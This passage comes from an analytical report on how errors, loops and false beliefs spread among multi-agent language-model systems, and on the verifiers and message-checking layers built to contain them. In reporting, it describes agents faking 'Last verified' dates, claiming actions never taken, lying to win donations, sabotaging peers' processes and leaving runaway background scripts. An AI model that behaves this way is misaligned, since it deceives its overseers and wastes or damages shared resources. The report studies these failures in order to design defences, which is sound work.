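| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

If the nine models had erred independently, their vote on MNLI would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The first five models provided 90% of the effective votes. Methods that give more weight to better models closed at most 11% of the gap.

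Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the effective number was also 2.0 on RewardBench, where the models chose the better of two responses.

### Do stronger models err more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after controlling for shared developers and, where the data allowed, shared architectures. On the 71-model leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2 points for having the same developer. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer or architecture mattered more than accuracy.

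The questions could explain part of this pattern. Strong models get the easy ones right, so a larger share of their remaining errors will be on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. They also make fewer errors overall, so two strong models can have fewer errors in common than two weak ones, even if a larger proportion of their errors coincide.

Making the same mistake is also different from copying one another. In the song experiment, models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the level of the human participants in a similar 2006 experiment. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) seems to report the reverse. It finds that small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time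 and corrected almost none. It attributes this to agents locking in the first agent's decision. But strong models would also agree almost every time if each would have made the same decision separately, so agreement alone is poor evidence of copying.

### What mixing model families achieves

The most direct test of mixing models comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open models from five families judge the same claims and measured "false agreement", the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then

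false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and r is 0.36, false agreement is 9.8%. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but using models that accept only 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same. Their main comparison used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to estimate whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so developers will probably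 gain more by testing specific pairs than by choosing models from different families.

Finding every error that two models share requires knowing which claims are true. Without that knowledge, Gorbett and colleagues can still detect some shared errors by also asking about the opposite of each claim. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the test misses the mistake.

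### Shared evidence

Agents running on different models can make the same mistake if they read the same false page. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, notes that a large majority can then reflect a single error. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* studies this by varying the share of retrieved documents that trading agents have in common. Removing messages between agents does not remove this source of agreement, so researchers must also vary the documents to isolate the model's contribution.

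Adding a reviewer with access to the evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed of true fragments that suggested a false rumour. More than half still accepted the rumour, both under majority voting and when a judge with the original material reviewed the case.

Shared information can make a sensible prediction fail. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), drivers received a forecast about other drivers. The agents kept avoiding the road that had been less crowded, even though their journeys on the other road were long. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged under 60 minutes per journey, but no agent did. Mixed groups of people and agents had lower total costs than groups of agents alone, perhaps because people's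 responses to the forecast varied more.

Agents often check what their peers tell them. *The Troy Moment* (2026) examined six sets of records from groups of coding agents that shared a message board. After one agent posted a diagnosis, the others typically inspected the relevant code or test before endorsing it.

Separate checks can fail for the same reason. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes two agents that each tried to look up a football result, found that they had no internet access and concluded from "two independent checks" that nobody in the team could get the answer. They were right, but in other runs the same kind of exchange led teams to give up even though one agent had access and had failed to discover it.

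## Repetition loops and failures that build up in long runs

Agents can also fail without being wrong about anything. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 in which 20 researchers tested agents that had email accounts, chat access and their own servers. One agent, instructed to check its email and respond when appropriate, answered the same emails repeatedly because the instruction gave it no reason to stop. The researchers told it to keep track of its replies and eventually restricted it to unread messages.

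In another test, a resource ran out without any loop. A researcher asked two agents to remember their conversations, and each started a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. After the tenth, the email server stopped working, and the agents had not told their owner that storage use was growing. Correcting a false belief would not have helped in either case. In longer runs, though, false beliefs, repetition and resource exhaustion can make one another worse, and identifying which one caused a collapse takes some care.

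### Announcing an action without taking it

In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble leaving its computer sessions in the AI Village. According to AI Digest's model-written timeline, Gemini sent more than 40 messages in a row after being told to stop. They were all variations on "This computer session has become very long" and a promise to stop using the computer. A human eventually had to step in.

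Gemini probably kept sending the message for two reasons. Announcing the end of a session doesn't end it, so Gemini's reason for sending the message was still there afterwards. Each message also became part of the context for the next one, and language models tend to continue patterns in their context. After 40 near-identical messages, another one is the most predictable continuation. New text from outside or a memory reset that removes the copies can break the pattern.

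In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Ash got stuck in a similar way, but people kept its loop going. A researcher demanded that Ash leave a chat server, and Ash agreed. It then announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but replied again whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed. The dispute ended when Ash's owner told it that it could stay.

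### Errors that make further errors more likely

An agent's context can also contain its earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such mistakes lead to more of them, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

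If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. This falls to one half at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p),

which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Small gains in accuracy therefore allow much longer runs. But accuracy didn't stay constant. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, yet within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors, and its accuracy on individual turns kept falling.

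Sinha and colleagues tested whether the decline came only from the growing length of the context. They replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written and varied the share that were wrong. Accuracy dropped somewhat by turn 100 even when every earlier answer was correct, which is the effect of length. It dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not self-conditioning. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models at the time, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

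A simple model shows when this becomes a runaway loop. Let f be the share of earlier answers that are wrong, and suppose the next answer is wrong with probability a + bf. Here a is the error rate with a clean history and b is the strength of self-conditioning. The share of errors settles where f = a + bf, so

f = a / (1 − b).

With a = 0.01, the long-run error rate is 1% without self-conditioning, 2% if b is 0.5, and 10% if b is 0.9. If b reaches 1, errors keep accumulating until nearly every answer is wrong. These values are only illustrative, but they show that self-conditioning can raise the error rate slightly or ruin a run, depending on b.

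The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. That was a good strategy here because the word list and all the earlier words were still in the context, so a model could start again from them. An agent in the AI Village often can't do this, because its notes may be all it has left of an earlier session.

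Other remedies were less reliable. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only if a recent turn contains all the information the task needs, such as a running total. Telling models to recheck their work helped the Gemma models at first, but then filled their context sooner and made accuracy collapse. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

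Sinha and colleagues looked for the same problem in more realistic tasks by reading annotated agent failures on three benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning appeared in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the controlled test, since an agent may repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it rather than because its context contains earlier mistakes. The models date from 2025, and agents that reason before acting are probably less affected.

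### Agents that keep answering each other

Two agents can sustain a loop even if neither would repeat itself alone. Suppose each message in a group of n agents prompts each of the others to reply with probability p. A message then gets p(n − 1) replies on average, which works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. With two agents and p = 0.9, a conversation lasts 10 messages on average. With five agents, the conversation can keep growing once p is above 0.25.

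Shapira and colleagues set p to 1 by instructing Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted about an hour, until the agents shut down the scheduled jobs that were relaying the messages. By then they had designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for. So a conversation can waste resources even while its content develops, and a filter for repeated text would have missed this one.

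In another test, Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with this supposed twin. Ash correctly worked out what was happening but did nothing about it. The false belief sustained the loop for about six minutes, until Flux resolved the confusion by itself.

The agents were worse at ending loops they had handed over to software. When a researcher asked Ash to keep updating and monitoring a file, Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten files, it listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill, but it left both scripts running. Flux also created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash. An agent can see a circular conversation in its context, but a background script doesn't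 appear there unless the agent checks on it.

Observers can also see a loop where there isn't one. The researchers designed these tests after an incident in which two agents seemed unable to stop talking, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

### When every agent retries at once

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents had no separate way to coordinate, and they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. One program makes 108,000 requests in an hour at that rate, so 22 of them would produce the experiment's 2.4 million requests in about an hour. The system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million, or roughly one in 20,500.

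An agent has a reason to retry a rejected request because its job is still unfinished. If other agents retry more often, it makes sense for each agent to do the same, although together they only make the queue worse. This can happen without any agent believing anything false. The figures don't show how much work was lost, because the system might have accepted only 117 jobs even if the agents had retried less often.

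The usual engineering remedy is to wait longer after each failure. A program that waits one second, then two, then four, and keeps doubling makes 12 attempts in the first hour instead of 108,000. Copies of one model that start together might still retry at the same moments, so the waits should also vary randomly. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and how inclined the model is to collaborate.

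Agents can also block one another. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first, but they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed the others' processes. Each round gave all three more reason to continue, because one agent's repair undid another's work.

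Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents realised that their peers had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, then cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human. Once they no longer believed their peers were hostile, they could stop fighting, but their instructions still conflicted until someone gave way.

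### The pressure campaign in the AI Village

A belief in hostile intentions spread through the AI Village in August 2026. At the time, Claude Opus 4.6 was trading on Manifold Markets, where people bet on future events with a currency called mana. Claude Opus 4.5 was writing a newsletter, and GLM-5.2 was looking after the agents' well-being. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by an observer, floomf2653, reconstructs the episode with links to the Village's recordings. Its times are approximate, and it gives August 5 for some events that its own links date to August 6.

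Opus 4.6 had a mana loan due on August 7. Shortly before noon on August 6, it realised that all its money was tied up in bets. One was on the tennis player Sinner, whom it had wrongly credited with two Grand Slam titles. It considered selling at a loss, and floomf2653 concludes that it still meant to repay the loan.

At about 1:55 p.m., Opus 4.5 wrote to three Manifold users about the sale and asked them to send money. Immediately afterwards, a hacker got into Opus 4.6's trading account and transferred out most of the mana. Opus 4.5 then told the three users not to send anything. Half an hour later, one of them asked that Opus 4.6 send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.5 relayed the request to the agents' chat and to a second user. Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed message and said the person should email it directly. Opus 4.5 passed this reply on to the other two users but not to the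 second user, whose conversation therefore contained the request without the refusal.

Meanwhile, GLM-5.2 had started monitoring messages to Opus 4.6. At 3:16 p.m. it classed a new request for repayment as the 58th instance of "Pattern 14", the agents' label for attempts at manipulation. At 3:24 it announced a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" in the chat. At 3:57 Opus 4.6 edited its memory, changing an instruction to ignore all spam to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". More users wrote in over the following hours, some with gifts of mana to help repay the loan, and the agents counted them as part of the campaign.

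At 9:42 the next morning, Opus 4.5 opened its conversation with the second user, who was offering to help cover the loan. Its own message relaying the demand appeared above the offer. Opus 4.5 didn't remember sending the message, which contradicted the story the agents now shared, so it wondered whether it had been hacked. GLM-5.2 accepted this as another case of Pattern 14. Just after noon, Opus 4.6 said it would not pay the lender even if someone gave it the full amount.

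Each step had some basis in fact. The break-in was real, although the agents later learned that the hacker apparently meant well, and refusing to send money on the strength of a relayed message was sensible. The agents' mistake was to treat every later request as evidence of a campaign. Even without a campaign, a lender would ask for repayment, and so would people who had bet on whether the loan would be repaid. Such messages should barely have changed the agents' estimate of how likely a campaign was. But once the agents expected manipulation, even an offer of help seemed to confirm it.

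floomf2653 argues that GLM-5.2's framing led Opus 4.6 to abandon the loan. The order of events fits, but Opus 4.6 also gave another reason, that paying would use up its balance and contradict its goal. It might have refused without GLM-5.2, particularly after losing most of its mana. The evidence is better for Opus 4.5's belief that it had been hacked, because the missing reply and the forgotten message explain why its own words looked foreign to it.

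Three agents later gave a different account in a draft article, describing small payments from dozens of users as the community spontaneously restoring Opus 4.6's balance. Manifold charges 10 mana to send a message, and according to floomf2653, these users were paying to tell Opus 4.6 to repay its debt. The agents had first called this pressure, and both accounts were wrong about at least some of the messages.

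### What made simulated towns collapse

The Village kept running after this episode, so it can't show which kinds of failure destroy a group. Simulations in which agents can die give better evidence. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns used a single model and the fifth used a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. Their energy fell constantly, and recharging it cost credits, which they could earn, receive from others or steal. An agent died if its energy reached zero or the town voted to remove it.

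The table combines the developers' figures with crime totals for the Grok, Gemini and GPT-5-mini towns from *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026). Crimes are successful assaults, thefts and acts of arson. Confirmed lies are statements that the developers checked against the simulation's records.

| Model | Survivors | Crimes | Confirmed lies | Developers' description |
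|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | Stability |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | Shared hallucination |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 | Complexity |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | Dysfunction |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | Collapse |

False statements don't explain which agents died. The Gemini agents made up elaborate stories with no basis in the state of their world, and all ten survived. The Claude agents told the most confirmed lies, and they all survived too. In most of these lies, an agent that still had credits claimed to have run out in order to get donations. The count for Claude excludes 11 other cases in which the agents had declared that they were running experiments on deception.

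Exhaustion explains more of the deaths than crime does. Yetman reports that the GPT-5-mini agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive and died within a week, having committed almost no crimes. The Grok agents all died within four days. Their crimes may have contributed, since a theft takes credits that the victim needs for energy, but crime alone can't be the explanation, because it made up a smaller share of their actions (4.6%) than of the Gemini agents' (5.3%). Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town, using inexpensive models, and say that repeated runs had broadly the same outcomes but different numbers.

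Behaviour also depended on which other agents lived in the town. Only 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions were crimes in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to more law-abiding neighbours, although the town had only three Grok agents and differences in circumstances could also have contributed.

The mixed town also had a false record, similar to the Village's phantom contact list. The agents proposed creating a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival, and two of them published a welcome letter. They lost time because of the false record, but there is no evidence that it caused any deaths.

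It is harder to tell whether repetition caused any of the deaths. The GPT-5-mini agents may have spent their last days repeating a useless action, or doing various things unrelated to energy. The developers scored each town on 11 indicators, from votes cast to buildings visited, but none measures how often an agent repeated itself.

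## Verifier agents and checks on messages

Most of the errors described so far spread because agents relied on them before anyone checked them. One remedy is a verifier, an agent or program that checks claims or work before others use them, but simply adding one may achieve little. The verifier that Becker and colleagues added to their debates never raised accuracy, and the reviewers in the frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested didn't stop the planted notice from spreading. A verifier needs to see the right evidence, and the system has to act on its objections.

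### Where a check can sit

Developers can have a verifier check every message before it is delivered, to keep false claims from reaching a second agent. At that point, the verifier often has little evidence to check a claim against. For example, it would have had to search for o3's contact list to find out that the list didn't exist.

When one agent passes finished work to the next, a verifier can compare the work with its sources. Agents may skip this check unless the system requires it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence.

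A central coordinator receives reports from every worker, so it can notice when two reports conflict, but it usually doesn't see the evidence behind them. Its errors also spread furthest, as they did in Xie's star networks.

A check on the final result can catch faults that no single component has. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because components can interact badly even when each works as designed. Anthropic's flooded job queue is one example.

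A final result can hide what the agents failed to do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* analyses more than 2,500 runs in which agents had private files and worked for different people or organisations. In one run, a legal agent listed an expert's report as "not provided", although a colleague it had never contacted had the file. A verifier that read only the final document couldn't have known that the report was available.

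### Base rates and second verifiers

Suppose agents make 1,000 claims, of which 10% are false. A verifier catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True claims | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All claims | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

For example, a verifier might reject 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones. If it checks 1,000 claims and 100 are false, the share of false claims falls from 10% to 2.3% (20 of the 875 it accepts), but 36% of its rejections are mistakes (45 of 125). If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were false, it would reject 8 false claims and about 50 true ones, so 86% of its rejections would be mistakes. A verifier with a fixed rate of false alarms therefore becomes less useful as the agents it checks improve. Its mistakes can also be harmful, for instance if it rejects the only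 report that a dam is about to release water.

Developers could add a second verifier with the same error rates and pass only the claims that both accept. The benefit depends on how strongly the two verifiers' mistakes are correlated:

| Second verifier | False claims passed | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 45 |
| Independent mistakes | 4 | 88 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 12 | 66 |
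| Same blind spots | 20 | 45 |

Adding a second, independent verifier catches 16 of the 20 false claims that the first one missed, but nearly doubles the number of true claims wrongly rejected. A second verifier with the same blind spots as the first makes the same decisions, so it uses more compute without changing which claims are accepted.

### An error bound and its assumption

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, states the benefit of a verifier as a theorem. In the model, the group acts only if one agent proposes an action and a verifier approves it. Let p be the probability that the proposal is wrong, and q the probability that the verifier misses an error. If the two events are independent, the group acts on an error with probability pq. If they have correlation ρ, the probability is

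pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

This is the same formula that Gorbett and colleagues used for false agreement between two models. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, it gives:

| Correlation | Errors that get through, as a share of all proposals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% |
| 0.67 | 10.0% |

A correlation of 0.3 nearly triples the number of errors that get through. At a correlation of two-thirds, the highest possible with these rates, the verifier catches no errors.

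Developers do not need to assume independence if they measure q on errors that the proposing agent actually made. The product pq is then exactly the chance that the agent makes an error and the verifier approves it. The worked example with 1,000 claims measures q this way, so it needs no correlation term. If developers measure q on other errors, such as planted ones, pq may be wrong because the verifier may not do equally well on the agent's own mistakes.

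Mistakes are probably not independent. Banu cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Singh and Pawar's handoff checks also tended to miss the same errors as one another.

Using another run of the same model as the verifier may not help much either. According to Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, when a GPT or Claude model fails a task it sometimes passes, all its failed runs miss the same field in the same way about 74% of the time. Two wrong runs will therefore often agree. Toloka sells AI evaluation and these are its own data, but the finding fits the evidence on shared errors.

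Banu suggests using different kinds of checks, such as running a program or querying a tool, because they won't necessarily fail in the same cases as a language model. A test that runs the code can catch an error that every model in the group misses.

### A layer that checks messages

Xie and colleagues built a software layer that intercepts messages between agents. Developers can add it without changing which agents read one another's work.

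The layer first uses GPT-4o-mini to split a message into separate claims. It then compares each claim with a stored graph of earlier claims, which records where each came from and whether the layer has confirmed it. A small entailment model does the comparison and gives the claim one of three labels:

| Label | Relation to confirmed claims | What the layer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Follows from them | Releases the claim and records it as confirmed |
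| Red | Contradicts them | Returns the claim to its sender for correction |
| Yellow | Neither | Verifies the claim or forwards it with a warning |

Verification takes a lot of time and computation, so the developer chooses how many yellow claims get it. The "Speed" setting verifies none and forwards them all with a tag marking them as uncertain. "Balanced" verifies only those from agents with a lot of influence, such as one that summarises the others' work or makes the final decision. "Strict" verifies all of them. To verify a claim, the layer looks for outside evidence and a language model judges the claim. The claim then becomes green or red, or stays yellow if the evidence is inconclusive.

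If a message contains any red claim, the layer blocks the whole message. It sends the rejected claims back with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite them. After a fixed number of retries, it drops claims that are still red, and it tags those that are still yellow as high-risk and forwards them.

The retry limit prevents the sender and the layer from looping forever. Repeated attempts can also make a false claim more likely to get through. If a verifier misses a false claim 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, and the sender submits the same claim three times, the chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

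o3's contact list shows what each setting could do. The claim would start as yellow. Speed would pass it to Sonnet 3.7 with a warning, whereas Strict would look for evidence of the list. But if the verifier ever confirmed the list by mistake, the layer would mark a later message denying its existence as red and block it.

### What the layer achieved and what it cost

Xie and colleagues tested the layer in three frameworks by planting one false claim per run, worded either plainly or in one of two more persuasive ways. They counted a defence as successful if the claim didn't end up in the final product. They compared the layer with self-review, in which each agent reviews and revises its own message before sending it. The two middle columns of the table below show averages of the paper's separate results for each kind of wording.

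| Defence | Success overall | Plain wording | Persuasive wording | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 101 | 13,212 |
| Speed | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 150 | 20,789 |
| Balanced | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 179 | 30,947 |
| Strict | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 215 | 56,314 |

The main result, a rise from 0.32 to over 0.89, therefore compares the layer with self-review, not with an undefended group. Nearly all of the rise comes from persuasively worded claims. When the claim was worded plainly, about 90% of tasks in these frameworks ended without it even with no defence, so self-review gave no visible benefit and the layer added about seven percentage points. These results are better evidence that the layer stops deliberately persuasive claims than that it stops ordinary mistakes. A natural error could fall anywhere between plain and persuasive,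 since an agent can state a mistake convincingly without meaning to deceive.

Balanced seems to have the best trade-off between performance and token use of the three settings. It did almost as well as Strict with 55% of the tokens, which supports using the token-heavy checks on influential agents.

More checking didn't always help. For one combination of task and wording in the LangGraph framework, 45% of runs succeeded under Strict and 82.5% under Speed. The verifier may have wrongly confirmed the planted claim in some Strict runs, and the layer would then have treated every repetition of it as green. This can't happen under Speed, which never verifies yellow claims.

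Blocking was essential to the defence. When Xie and colleagues removed it but kept the detection, the success rate was 3.1%, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Checking whole messages without splitting them into claims gave a success rate of 40.0%.

The main gap in the evidence is that it doesn't show how the layer affects true claims. The success measure covers only the planted error, so a layer that blocked half of all claims could still get a perfect score. The layer may mislabel claims, because it uses the least accurate of the three entailment models that Xie and colleagues compared.

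### Moving the checks around

*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARGUS, a method that places corrective agents on only some of the connections in a group, because checking every message takes a lot of computation. ARGUS starts with connections that lie on many of the shortest routes between agents. After each round, it moves the checks towards busy connections and those whose messages resemble the false conclusion that someone appears to be promoting. A corrective agent checks each message sentence by sentence against its internal knowledge and rewrites anything false, adding an explanation meant to persuade the receiving agent.

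The researchers tested ARGUS on MisinfoTask, a set of 108 realistic tasks. Each task comes with four to eight plausible but false arguments to plant and the facts that refute them. GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10 how closely the group's final answer matched the aim of the misinformation. The table averages the results for four models and three ways of planting the arguments.

| Defence | Misinformation score | Tasks completed successfully |
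|---|---|---|
| No misinformation planted | 1.28 | 87.5% |
| None | 4.71 | 70.8% |
| Self-check | 4.41 | 72.2% |
| Cutting off suspicious agents | 3.95 | 70.7% |
| ARGUS | 3.40 | 78.0% |

ARGUS lowered the misinformation score by about 28%. Li and colleagues also report that task success improved by 10.33%, which must be a relative figure because the averages differ by only about 7 percentage points. Self-checks did little, as in Xie's experiments. Cutting off suspicious agents reduced misinformation but didn't help the group finish its tasks, possibly because it also removed useful messages.

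Moving the checks produced most of the benefit. When the researchers kept them in place, the misinformation score rose from 3.4 to about 4.3, which erased roughly 70% of the improvement. Giving the corrective agents the right answer lowered the score only from 3.4 to 3.2. The remaining misinformation was therefore probably due less to gaps in the corrective agents' knowledge than to messages they didn't see and readers they didn't convince.

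This result depends on the study's definition of misinformation as claims that contradict what a model learned in training. ARGUS therefore has the same limit as the defences that Xu and colleagues tested, and would help little with claims about the agents' own recent work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that information that changes over time would need other defences. The four models in the study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also out of date.

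### How verification fails in ordinary work

Unlike these experiments, which planted errors, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) was an early study of how groups fail without planted errors. It sorted the failures in 1,642 records from seven frameworks into 14 kinds. Three kinds concerned verification and together made up 23.5% of the failures. Agents checked the work wrongly (9.1%), checked it incompletely or not at all (8.2%), or stopped too early (6.2%). Many verifiers made only superficial checks. In one test, adding a check against the task's overall goal raised success by 15.6%.

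Later work with newer models still finds the problem. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same catalogue to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems.

| Model | Wrong verification in failed runs | Wrong verification in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Repeating steps, by contrast, was almost as common in Gemini's successful runs (59%) as in its failed ones (71%). IBM and UC Berkeley analyzed 310 runs by the same three models and call wrong verification the strongest predictor of failure. That link is partly true by definition, because an agent that gives a wrong diagnosis and says it has checked it has both failed and verified wrongly. The link therefore doesn't show that better verification would have led the agent to the right diagnosis. Still, Cemri, Pan and Stoica's advice not to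 let a model "declare success" itself seems sound, because a wrong answer does less damage when the agent admits it is uncertain.

Agents working together rarely seem to check each other's claims unprompted. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, which used models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test a peer's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they tested claims about files or systems only when the procedure forced them to. One lead agent accepted another agent's website quotations and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the pages.

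The coding agents in *The Troy Moment* usually checked one another's diagnoses, and they could all see the same code. Agents with private files often can't check a peer's claim without asking that same peer.

Agents don't always act on the problems they notice. A shopping agent saw that a warehouse list showed items in stock that the seller had said would be unavailable for 18 days, but it still gave up on the purchase. In a software team, one agent flagged a malicious package with the word "BLOCK", but the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway. Both cases resemble Xie's test without blocking, where detection alone was nearly useless.

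### Records of checks that never happened

An agent can also report a check or an action that never took place. In an example from Microsoft, an agent says it has added a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking, but the special requests field is still empty. A verifier that reads only the conversation would probably pass this. To catch such errors, Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench, a benchmark of 507 tasks, checks the system's state after the agent finishes.

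Errors can build up when agents share records. Failure-First, an AI safety project, found this in a file of its own statistics, which listed 17,311 test results as graded by a language model and 220 as ungraded. A human queried the database and found that the true numbers were 10,944 and 6,342. Agents had repeatedly updated the file's "Last verified" date without running a query. In at least one case, an agent "verified" the file by comparing it with a second file that other agents had filled in from the first.

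Each new date made the number look better established. An agent that reads "Last verified" has no reason to repeat the query, and completed checks in the file include an updated date. The agents could have done this without intending to deceive anyone.

The project never identified the session that introduced the false number. An agent may once have labelled a total as the graded count, since 17,311 is almost exactly the true number of all results, graded or not (17,286). The file's total was therefore nearly right, and a check that only added up the numbers would have found little wrong. This single case, described by the project in which it happened, shows how a false record can persist but not how common such records are.

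Failure-First proposes that every number labelled "verified" should come with the time of the query and a hash of the result, and that the label should expire. It also recommends random re-checks and a human check before numbers leave the project. The hash helps only if software calculates it rather than the model, since o3 reported hashes for files that didn't exist. Similarly, Banu proves that if software assigns a trust label according to the channel through which a message arrived, nothing written in the message can change the label.

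A genuine record still proves only that a query ran. If an agent at Failure-First counted all the results instead of only the graded ones, its query would have produced a valid time and hash for the wrong number.

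## Source retrieval, memory pruning and the correction of false beliefs

A verifier usually checks a false claim only once. If it misses the error, agents can keep reading the claim in their memories and shared files for weeks, so developers can also change what agents read and remember, for example by making them find a source for each claim or by deleting doubtful memories.

### Finding a source first

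Under retrieval grounding, an agent must search for sources on a claim, read them and use the claim only if at least one supports it.

Retrieving a source corrects a false belief only if the source is independent of the agents. The agents Yu and colleagues studied accepted false claims mainly because their searches returned pages that members of their own group had written. An agent looking for o3's contact list could similarly have found the empty file that Sonnet 3.7 created for it.

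Suppose a collection the agents can't edit has a supporting page for 60% of true claims and 2% of false ones. Finding a page multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 30, which raises a 50% probability to 97%. If agents can add pages for whatever they believe, those figures might rise to 80% and 50%. Finding a page would then multiply the odds by only 1.6, which raises a 50% probability to 62%.

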